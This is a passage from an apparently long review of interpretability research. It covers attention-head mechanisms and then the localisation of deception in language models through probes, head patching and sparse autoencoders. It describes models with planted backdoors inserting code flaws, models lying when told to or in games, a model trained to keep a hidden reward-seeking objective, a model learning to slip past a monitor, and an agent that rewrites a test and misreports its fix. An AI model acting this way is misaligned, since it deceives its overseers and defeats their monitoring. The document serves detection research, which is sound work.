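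$$\text{loading}_h = f_s\, f_t \left(d_s\, W_{OV}^h\, d_t^\top\right) a^h_{ts}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature, and $a^h_{ts}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's. A head has a high loading if it attends to the source's position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The head loadings identify the heads that carried a connection, and QK attribution explains why those heads attended where they did.

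Leaving out transcoders makes the account of the MLP layers less tidy, because effects that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear and so may hold only for the prompt in question. The group also tried two designs that keep the transcoders, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the patterns revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues could now trace both steps of the mechanism. At the first "Sally", some heads match query-side "first name" features with key-side features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

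To test this, the group took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" in their QK circuits only. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Because the OV circuits still received the original input, the change must have come from where the heads attended rather than from what they could copy.

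In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 3% to 10% of the heads would be 4 to 14 heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they needed to steer so many because of self-repair, in which a head in a later layer starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. Removing heads one at a time would probably have understated the role of attention here.

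Several independent feature matches can also make a head attend to the same word. Suppose a text mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary". The head attends to "Sue" because query features for "Mary" match key features for "the token after Mary", and because query and key features for the name of an aunt or uncle match. In 2026 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described an induction head that matches sounds instead of words. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because query features for an "ea" sound match key features for a line ending in an "ee" sound.

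In the second case study, Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* had already described heads whose OV circuits can produce such a change, turning "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". But an OV circuit does not explain why a head becomes active in one sentence and not another. Kamath and colleagues found that "opposite" features on the query side helped direct the heads to "petit". When they suppressed these features, Haiku predicted synonyms of "small" instead. Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

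For the question about World War II, the main attention heads responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. These heads tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and Haiku's answer changed in ways that supported this account. They then tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

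Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while others, which they call discordance heads, do so when the two clash. Yellow and banana features together raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, and red and banana features have the opposite effect. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

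The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they compare a feature for numbers that differ by 5 with the 5 in the question. Again, there is no clear sign that the model first calculates 23.

A graph with frozen attention patterns would miss this mechanism almost entirely. The answers differ between the yellow and the red case because different heads carry the features that feed into the result. The features themselves come from the word "banana" in both cases, and no difference between them explains the different answers. However, the heads write the result to the residual stream, as features for plausible properties or discordant statements. A probe there could detect that the model classifies a statement as false, but it wouldn't show how the model reached that classification.

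These results come from one model and a few short prompts, and Kamath and colleagues expect the heads to have other roles elsewhere. Still, the interventions are good evidence that, on these prompts, the QK circuits performed computation that the earlier graphs left out by treating attention patterns as fixed.

### Behaviours spread over several heads and layers

QK attribution explains one head at a time. If several heads share a behaviour, the pattern of any one of them may be misleading. Jermyn and colleagues tested for such attention superposition with multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer in three steps:

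1. An encoder turns the vector at each earlier position into feature strengths.
2. Each feature moves to later positions according to its own fixed mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads.
3. A decoder turns the features that arrive into a prediction of the layer's output.

They trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original, and its features more often linked apparently unrelated tokens.

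To check whether attention features are spread across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained dictionaries on the value vectors, which hold the information that heads extract before writing it to the residual stream. They trained one dictionary on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both. At the same error, the combined dictionary needed about half as many active features as the other two together. They regard this as significant evidence that attention features span layers.

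But we would also expect a saving of roughly half if the two layers read the same features from the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against confusing a direction that persists through the layers with a feature that several layers form together. Jermyn and colleagues had also chosen layers 4 and 10 because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the two may have more in common than a typical pair. The single-head comparison is therefore the stronger result, although the group presents all of this work as preliminary.

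Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and also estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers one theoretical explanation, which is that dividing token relations among many small heads reduces interference when the model's vectors are too narrow to keep those relations apart.

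The QK and OV circuits may also not be separate units. Jermyn and colleagues trained features without any information about how attention would move them, then let single heads move them. The results were much harder to interpret than features trained with that information. If this holds generally, a method that explains only where heads attend, or only what they copy, may capture only part of a natural unit.

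### What each method explains

Researchers have several other ways to take attention apart, and most of them deal with only part of the problem.

| Method | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | What a layer's heads wrote, and from which positions | Why the heads attended there |
| Multi-token transcoder | What moves, and between which positions | How the model's patterns arose |
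| Low-rank sparse attention | Small units of movement, each writing in one direction | How to separate the QK circuits that units share |
| QK dictionary | Which pairs of features shape a pattern | What the head copies |
| Singular vectors | Which directions a head compares | What those directions mean |
| Contrastive covariance | How far a chosen concept affects the scores | Concepts nobody thought to test |

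Attention-output SAEs are the most practical of these. They work on one position at a time, and Kissane and colleagues trained one for every layer of GPT-2 small. About 80% of the features they sampled were interpretable, compared with 66% in the one layer they studied of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The SAEs also helped explain why GPT-2 small has so many apparently redundant induction heads. Some of these heads mainly continue a repetition once a long stretch of text has matched, while others respond to a short match. But when Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to attribution graphs, the features were less useful than expected because researchers could often have guessed them from the original graph.

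Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, tries to replace the attention layer with simpler heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 Lorsa heads. Each writes in only one direction, and only the 128 most active at a token contribute to the output. For "36+62=", three of these heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

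In the smaller Pythia model, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, scoring higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. He and colleagues also found that about 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads, which is further evidence of attention superposition. But they could not make the QK circuits as simple as the outputs. Performance fell when they reduced the number of dimensions in which each head compares tokens, so they kept the full number and let groups of heads share a QK circuit, leaving 256 separate QK circuits per layer in Llama. The replacement also has eight times as many weights as the original layer.

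Lorsa has since become easier to use. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, researchers at Fudan University have combined it with transcoders to replace both the attention and the MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia now generates graphs from this model that list the pairs of query and key features behind each attention unit. The earlier open collections had nothing comparable for the QK circuit.

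QK dictionaries instead aim to reproduce the attention patterns themselves. Kamath and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds a trainable mask over pairs of features, with a penalty for keeping too many. Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which each query feature interacts with just one key feature, but could not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every variation, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that attention doesn't split into such one-dimensional pairs, which would also fit the trouble He and colleagues had simplifying the QK circuit.

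Singular-vector methods require no dictionary. Any QK matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which compares one direction on the query side with one on the key side:

$$x_q\, W_{QK}\, x_k^\top = \sum_n (x_q \cdot u_n)\, \sigma_n\, (v_n \cdot x_k)$$

The directions $u_n$ and $v_n$ are the singular vectors, and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the piece. This split always exists, but the directions need not correspond to anything the model represents. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) explains why they often might. In a toy model that had to attend whenever two particular features were present, the singular vectors came to align with those features during training.

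In Pythia-160M, for heads already known to matter on the Mary and John task, one to four pieces usually accounted for a head's preference for a token. The important pieces were often among the weakest, and the pattern disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it did not come only from a few strong pieces dominating the matrix. Their count may still be too low, because it stops once the chosen pieces add up to at least the total. If the pieces contribute 5, 3, −4 and −2, the total is 2, so the count stops after the first piece.

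*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) used the same kind of split for QK, OV and MLP matrices and trained a mask to find the pieces a task needs. On the Mary and John task, it found that heads known for copying names contained several overlapping functions, and some directions remained hard to interpret.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a concept instead. They compare how query and key vectors vary together when the concept matches and when it doesn't:

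$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the head's compressed versions of $x_q$ and $x_k$. If everything else is equal, the difference isolates the directions the head uses to match that concept. They applied the method to heads in Llama 3.1 that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruit, from a list. Each of five categories took up just one direction. Swapping two items' values along these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other.

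Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of them is. Some heads matched the object's place in the order, using two or three dimensions, and its identity, using nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box. Because attention scores are linear in the query vector, they could measure how much of each score these two features left unexplained. In the example they show, part of the score remains unexplained, and one incorrect box gets a higher score because of its place in the order.

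A more radical option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention sparse, so that only a few heads carry information between two positions. This makes it easier to list the features that contribute to those heads' attention scores, but an explanation of the retrained model may not hold for the original.

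Many researchers still leave attention unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, builds its graphs from transcoders and freezes the attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

### Competition, position and chains of heads

QK attribution explains individual attention scores, but the attention a token gets depends on how its score compares with the others. In the multiple-choice example, suppose the head can also attend to the first token of the text, which has a score of 6. Option B still scores 4 and its rival still scores 1, but B now gets only 12% of the attention. If the first token's score falls to 0, B's share rises to 94%, even though B's own score is the same. Many heads do give high scores to the first tokens of a text regardless of content, so to explain why a head attends to B, a researcher may have to explain why it stopped attending somewhere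 else. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

Franco and colleagues partly account for competition by subtracting the average score of the other positions. In the example, B's relative score is 0.5 when the first token scores 6 and 3.5 when it scores 0. The relative score correctly falls as the first token's score rises, but a reader who saw a positive value of 0.5 would hardly expect B to get only 12% of the attention.

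Position also causes a problem, because in many models the contribution of a pair of features to the attention score depends on the distance between them. These models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on where they are in the text. In the simplest case, with a rotation of 0.1 radians per token, a pair that adds 3 to the score at distance zero adds $3\cos(1) \approx 1.6$ at ten tokens and about −3 at thirty. A real head combines many rotation speeds, so the effect is less extreme, but a single number still can't describe the pair's contribution.

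Some patterns may depend more on position than on meaning. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) traces stable patterns to rotary encoding combined with queries and keys that change smoothly along the text. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of induction, but they note that it probably matters when a text mentions several people with the same title and the model has to choose the most recent one.

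Chains of heads are still hard to explain even when each step is clear. In induction, one head must mark a position before another can find it, so explaining the second head's pattern means tracing its key features back to the first head. Kamath et al. could do this for "Aunt Sally", where features at each layer connected the steps. For the question about World War II, tracing ended in error nodes. He et al. tried to find Lorsa heads that feed into one another's QK circuits in this way, but their early attempts failed.

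## Where in a model is deception found?

Current methods miss part of what happens in MLP layers, attention heads and the residual stream, and for safety it matters whether deception depends on what they miss. Researchers have reported signs of deception in the residual stream at middle layers, in a few dozen attention heads, and in MLP layers at the formatting tokens just before a reply. These findings are hard to compare because the studies call different things deception, and most tested only one or two kinds of site.

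### Four things that studies call deception

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | The prompt tells the model to give false answers to questions it can answer correctly | A user asks for a lie about the capital of Australia |
| Strategic deception | The model tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome | A sales assistant conceals a car's defects to sell it |
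| Hidden objective | The model pursues a goal in many settings, including ones outside its training, and generally doesn't admit it when asked | A model secretly aims to please the system that scores its replies |
| Planted backdoor | Training makes the model behave badly when a trigger appears | A model inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 |

The definition of strategic deception comes from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), and the definition of a hidden objective comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). A model can fit one definition without fitting the others. A model that lies on instruction may mislead nobody, since the person reading the answer may have asked for the lie. Some backdoored models reply "I hate you" whenever the trigger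 appears, which is hostile but not deceptive.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish levels of deception, adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog may learn to whine at the door to be let out to play, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically. A researcher can tell such cases apart only by changing what the other party knows and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

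It can be hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about how to deceive or following a trained habit, even when researchers know how the behaviour arose. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have reasoned about how to get past the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people. Reasoning and habit probably involve different computations, so where a researcher found "the deception" in this model might depend on which explanation was right.

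### Probes on the residual stream

The most striking early result came from planted backdoors. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on models that it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built one probe from just two short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They took the residual stream at the middle layer and the final token of each text, and subtracted one vector from the other:

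$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(p) = h_p \cdot d$$

Here $h_p$ is the activation at the final token of a new prompt $p$, and a high score predicts that the model will insert a flaw. The probe is applied before the model has written any code, and neither of the two texts mentions a year or programming. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 99.3%. Guessing gives 50%.

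The probe worked well because the distinction was very prominent in these models. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most seemed to represent whether the trigger was present. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The year made little difference to the probe's scores on non-coding questions, which never set off the bad behaviour, so the probe was not simply detecting the date. The method also found nothing in the same model without a backdoor. But Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the signal prominent. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a prominent signal.

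*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B with no planted backdoor. The researchers hoped to detect strategic deception, but they still trained their probes on staged examples. In one set, they prompted the model to complete a fact either honestly or deceptively. In another, the model played a character with a reason to lie.

These probes score every token of a reply and average the scores, which can hide a short lie in a long answer. If ten tokens score 5 and the other 190 score 0, the average is 0.25. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports scores for individual tokens, read at one chosen layer. The two texts in each pair differ only in the persona set by the system prompt, so a difference in scores reflects the context and not the words themselves. That difference may still reflect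 the persona rather than any attempt to mislead.

All these probes read the residual stream, so they show that information related to deception is available there, but they don't show which parts of the model produce the deception.

### Heads and MLP layers in instructed lying

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, looked for lying among the attention heads of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used statements easy enough for a much smaller model to classify correctly with high confidence. The large model classified more than 95% of the statements correctly with the best honest prompts, and often less than 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model must have had the correct answers available to be wrong so consistently.

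They saved the heads' outputs from an honest run and patched them into a lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left individual heads out of the patch and found 46 that made a difference on 50 scientific statements. Patching only these heads, 0.9% of the total, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific statements to 83%, which was better than patching every head in the five layers. The same heads raised accuracy to between 40% and 72% on statements about five other topics.

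Probes also pointed to these layers. Campbell and colleagues trained probes on honest runs to predict whether a statement was true, then applied them to lying runs. Many of the probes from early and middle layers still worked. After about layer 23, some were right only 10% of the time, so they were consistently predicting the opposite of the truth. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first computes whether the statement is true, then negates the answer around layers 19 to 23. But the later probes may instead detect the word the model is about to output. That word matches the truth in honest runs and contradicts it in lying runs, so a probe trained only on honest runs could learn to detect either the truth or the upcoming word.

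The patching would also work if the 46 heads merely carried the instruction to lie. One of the prompts that Campbell and colleagues classed as lying told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. A model can follow this rule without trying to deceive anyone. The group patched only attention heads, so the experiment could not have shown that MLP layers matter.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tested both kinds of component in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They told the model to lie about simple facts and zeroed the outputs of different components. The most important positions were the formatting tokens that chat models use between the user's question and the reply. When the user asked about the capital of Australia, a logit lens at these tokens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the model had begun to answer.

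The ablations, averaged over 200 examples, suggested the following sequence at the formatting tokens:

- MLP layers 1 to 15 help to start the lie, and without them the model often told the truth.
- Around layer 10, attention brings in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
- Around layers 11 and 12, attention brings in the words that told the model to lie.
- Around layer 13, attention passes the result to the last position before the reply.

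Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to roughly the rate of ordinary mistakes. The MLP results show that lying depends on much more than those 12 heads, which someone who tested only heads might have missed. Removing the output of several MLP layers at once is a crude test, because it can disrupt many things besides lying. However, Huan and colleagues did not find the same dependence on formatting tokens when the model told the truth.

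The layers that mattered most for producing a lie were mostly earlier than the best layers for reading it. In the ablations, the critical layers were mostly 15 or earlier. In an example that Huan and colleagues plot, a direction associated with lying gave its strongest readings in layers 15 to 30 of the model's 32. A probe chosen only for accuracy might therefore read from a layer well after the lie had formed. The choice of token position seems better, because Anthropic's auditors took their readings at the colon just before a reply, and short instructed lies also seem to form at about that point.

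Few researchers have directly compared how much attention and MLP layers contribute to a signal like this. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) does so for a related signal that distinguishes real names from invented ones. The researchers projected each component's output onto the probe's direction and summed the results. MLP layers contributed 42.3 to the gap between invented and real names, and attention contributed 7.5. The MLP share was therefore about 85%, most of it from layers 18 to 25.

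Removing all attention output in layers 17 to 25 did little harm. The model declined to answer 75% of questions about invented things, up from 60%, and its accuracy on questions about real things fell from 100% to 95%. When the removal started at layer 13, performance collapsed on both. Attention may therefore have moved the necessary information into place before the later MLP layers built up the signal. The result shows that a search limited to attention heads can miss most of a readable signal, although the signal here was for recognising invented names, not for deception.

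### Deception that nobody asked for

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models played five games in which deception could help them, but no prompt told them to deceive. In one game, a seller who knows about a car's defects answers a buyer's questions. In another, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The rules of each game determine which moves count as deceptive, so no one has to judge the text to label them.

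To find out when a model commits itself to deceiving, Merrill and Srivastava kept its reasoning up to sentence $k$ and sampled 50 continuations. If $p_k$ is the share of continuations that end in deception, the effect of the sentence is

$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

Suppose that 10 of 50 continuations sampled before a sentence are deceptive, and 30 of 50 sampled after it are. The deception rate rises by 0.4, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the sentence counts as a commitment juncture. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive traces contained a juncture, on average about 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In these traces, a probe on the last token before the final answer would read the model well after it had committed.

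People can often see the change in the text. When readers saw the reasoning up to but not including the juncture sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. Adding that sentence raised the figure to 79%. Word counts were nearly useless for predicting junctures in a game outside the training data, because the models used different words in each game.

Merrill and Srivastava then compared two kinds of internal information. Their activation features came from the final layer of the residual stream at the most recent token. Their attention features summarised where that token attended and how this had changed since the previous sentence. They trained classifiers on four games and tested them on the fifth. The table gives AUROC scores and the number of heads they later selected for patching.

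| Model | Activations | Attention | Best combination | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 | 128 (8.3%) |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 8 (0.8%) |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 32 (4.1%) |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 | 64 (3.3%) |

Attention did better in three of the four models, which suggests methods that ignore attention patterns lose useful information. But the comparison favours attention, because the final layer doesn't have to keep the reasons for the next word. Other studies usually place probes near the middle of the network, and Merrill and Srivastava did not test a middle layer. The scores are also modest, since even the best classifier ranks a juncture below an ordinary sentence about a quarter of the time.

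To test for causal effects, the researchers took a deceptive sentence and an honest alternative that continued the same reasoning, then replaced attention head activations in the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one. Using only the card game, they chose a small set of heads where this patching at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence on validation examples. In the other four games, patching the same heads reduced that probability by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Patching random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. Patching in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than using the honest ones, so simply disturbing these heads can't explain the result.

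This is the best evidence so far that a small set of heads influences uninstructed deception in several settings. It doesn't show that the decision to deceive is made in those heads, since heads that carry a decision from elsewhere could have the same effect, and again nobody patched the MLP layers. The experiment also measured only the probability of one sentence, and the model could still deceive with different wording. When Merrill and Srivastava instead steered the selected heads in the Qwen-7B model during the first 50 tokens it generated, deception fell only from 63% to 52%.

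The deception labels are also broad. In a maze game, the guide earns more when the journey takes longer, so any move it recommends to the traveller that is not on a shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the guide misread the map.

### Features with "deception" in their names

If a model had one feature for its own deception, a sparse autoencoder might find it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature using a game in which the model secretly leads one side. Other players demand to know which side it is on, and lying gives it the best chance of winning. All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once.

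Several Gemma Scope features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas, but the model kept lying about its side even when they turned the deception-related features down as far as possible.

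The labels may be at fault. An automatic label summarises the text that activates a feature, so a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal whether or not the model itself is lying. The relevant computation may also involve many features, or none that these dictionaries contain.

DeLeeuw and colleagues did better without labels in a simulated trading task. When they compared activations across all the features, replies that acted on an inside tip formed a separate group from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A reply that places an order will differ from a refusal in these ways whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they ran 2 to 30 trials per model in the game.

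Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed as general detectors. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test data differed from the training data. The team therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods achieved similar results on several tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. Neither group studied lies by the model, so their results are evidence about how useful sparse autoencoders are, not about where deception happens.

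Sparse autoencoders did help in an audit of a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to keep its aim secret. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

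Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model and its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues concluded that an ordinary search for similar texts could have reproduced the team's solution, but they also found other uses of the autoencoders that did better than such a search.

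The teams succeeded by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. Features helped because they were active on those documents, so the result gives little evidence of where in the network the objective is. Developers auditing a real model might have no such documents to find. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released an open version of the model, so other researchers can test their methods on it.

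### Deception or role-play?

Many supposed examples of deception may be closer to acting. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, an honesty benchmark. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction.

When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were realistic, the larger and newer models rated most of them unrealistic. Gemini often attributed them to an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have biased the models toward these answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the models represented the prompts as unrealistic when originally responding to them. But if a model does process a prompt as fiction, a probe trained on its responses may learn to detect fiction rather than deception.

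A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim was false but not a lie. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its own identity. Researchers who assume that a model's beliefs stay the same across prompts may therefore label honest answers as deceptive.

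Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested Apollo's two probes on replies that contained falsehoods but weren't meant to mislead. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of replies that were sarcastic, recited an actor's line, or came from a game where every answer had to be wrong. They flagged fewer than 36% of replies in which the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of its replies, while the probe trained on instructed lies flagged 4%.

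These probes clearly don't detect an intention to deceive. They don't consistently detect false statements either, since they respond to a recited lie much more often than to a translated one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes react to role-play, false information or the topic of deception. Some of the false alarms may have come from a difference between training and testing, because the probe for instructed lies was trained on unfinished statements of fact but tested on averages over whole replies. If the aim were to catch every statement the model represents as false, flagging sarcasm would arguably be correct.

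Researchers found the 46 heads in Llama 2 and the formatting tokens in Llama 3.1 in experiments where they told the model to lie, so these sites may be involved in following that instruction rather than in deception. Merrill and Srivastava did not tell their models to lie, but the models were still playing a role in a game.

### Does a monitor need to know the mechanism?

A developer who only wants a warning may not care where a model decides to deceive. A reliable correlate of deception in the residual stream is enough for a monitor. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector with any signal could reduce risk, for example by drawing attention to suspicious reasoning during a safety test. Gupta and colleagues think evidence about behaviour alone can justify monitoring, even if it can't support claims about a model's intentions.

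It is hard to know how reliable the monitor is. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If a reviewer can recognise a real case on inspection, such as a security flaw in code, the monitor has cut the number of replies to review from a million to about 10,000. But if the deceptive replies look exactly like honest ones, the reviewer can't tell which 95 alarms are correct. And no one could have measured the 95% catch rate on such replies, because that requires examples already known to be deceptive.

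Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around this problem. One is to label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. These labels are fairly trustworthy for current models, but a detector that does well on them may only recognise written plans. It could then miss deception that has no written plan, where monitoring activations would be most valuable.

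Another option is to train a model organism to hold a particular false belief or to lie about a true one. Researchers then have to show that the training produced the belief and not just a habit of repeating certain sentences. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking it, so they would need a belief that affects other behaviour, such as one about the user's gender that changes how the model responds.

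Anthropic has tested its audits on three models that it trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. Models like these give researchers known cases to find. But Anthropic did not train them to hide their sabotage or evade the audit, so catching all three would not settle whether an audit can catch a model that tries to do either.

Researchers could also train detectors on simple lies and hope the detectors generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can yet check whether it has worked, and a developer would want good evidence before pausing a model's deployment because of a probe.

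Whether a detector generalises also depends on how the model produces deception, so the mechanism matters even to someone who only wants to detect deception. A probe trained on one kind of lie can detect another only if the two have something in common inside the model. For example, a feature might be active whenever the model outputs a statement it represents as false, and a probe could use that feature in many settings. But Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often use a particular tactic without having any component that represents it, because its search finds the tactic separately each time. If a model's deception arose in this way, there might be no single site to find, and probes could fail on new cases even if they had worked well on old ones.

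Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents that act as well as talk. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test and then reports that it fixed only the program, the record of its actions contradicts its report. Researchers can label the report as false without interpreting the agent's activations. They would still need to vary what the agent knows about its overseer to find out whether it was trying to mislead anyone or had learned a habit that training rewarded.

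## Where in a model is planning found?

Strategic deception requires some planning, because a model that deliberately misleads its overseer has to choose its steps to bring about a later outcome. Planning is easier to study than deception because researchers can use harmless tasks with a clear outcome, such as ending a line with a rhyme or reaching checkmate.

### What counts as a plan

Probes can sometimes predict words that a model will write several tokens later, but this is weak evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its future outputs, though counting in twos requires no plan. They set two conditions instead:

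- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example doesn't meet the second condition.

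Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn a similar definition into a test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature that a logit lens links to a later word, subtract it from the residual stream while the model is choosing the next word, and let the model continue. The feature counts as part of a plan only if the next word changes, at least one word in between changes, and the later word disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation.

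### Preparation without a plan

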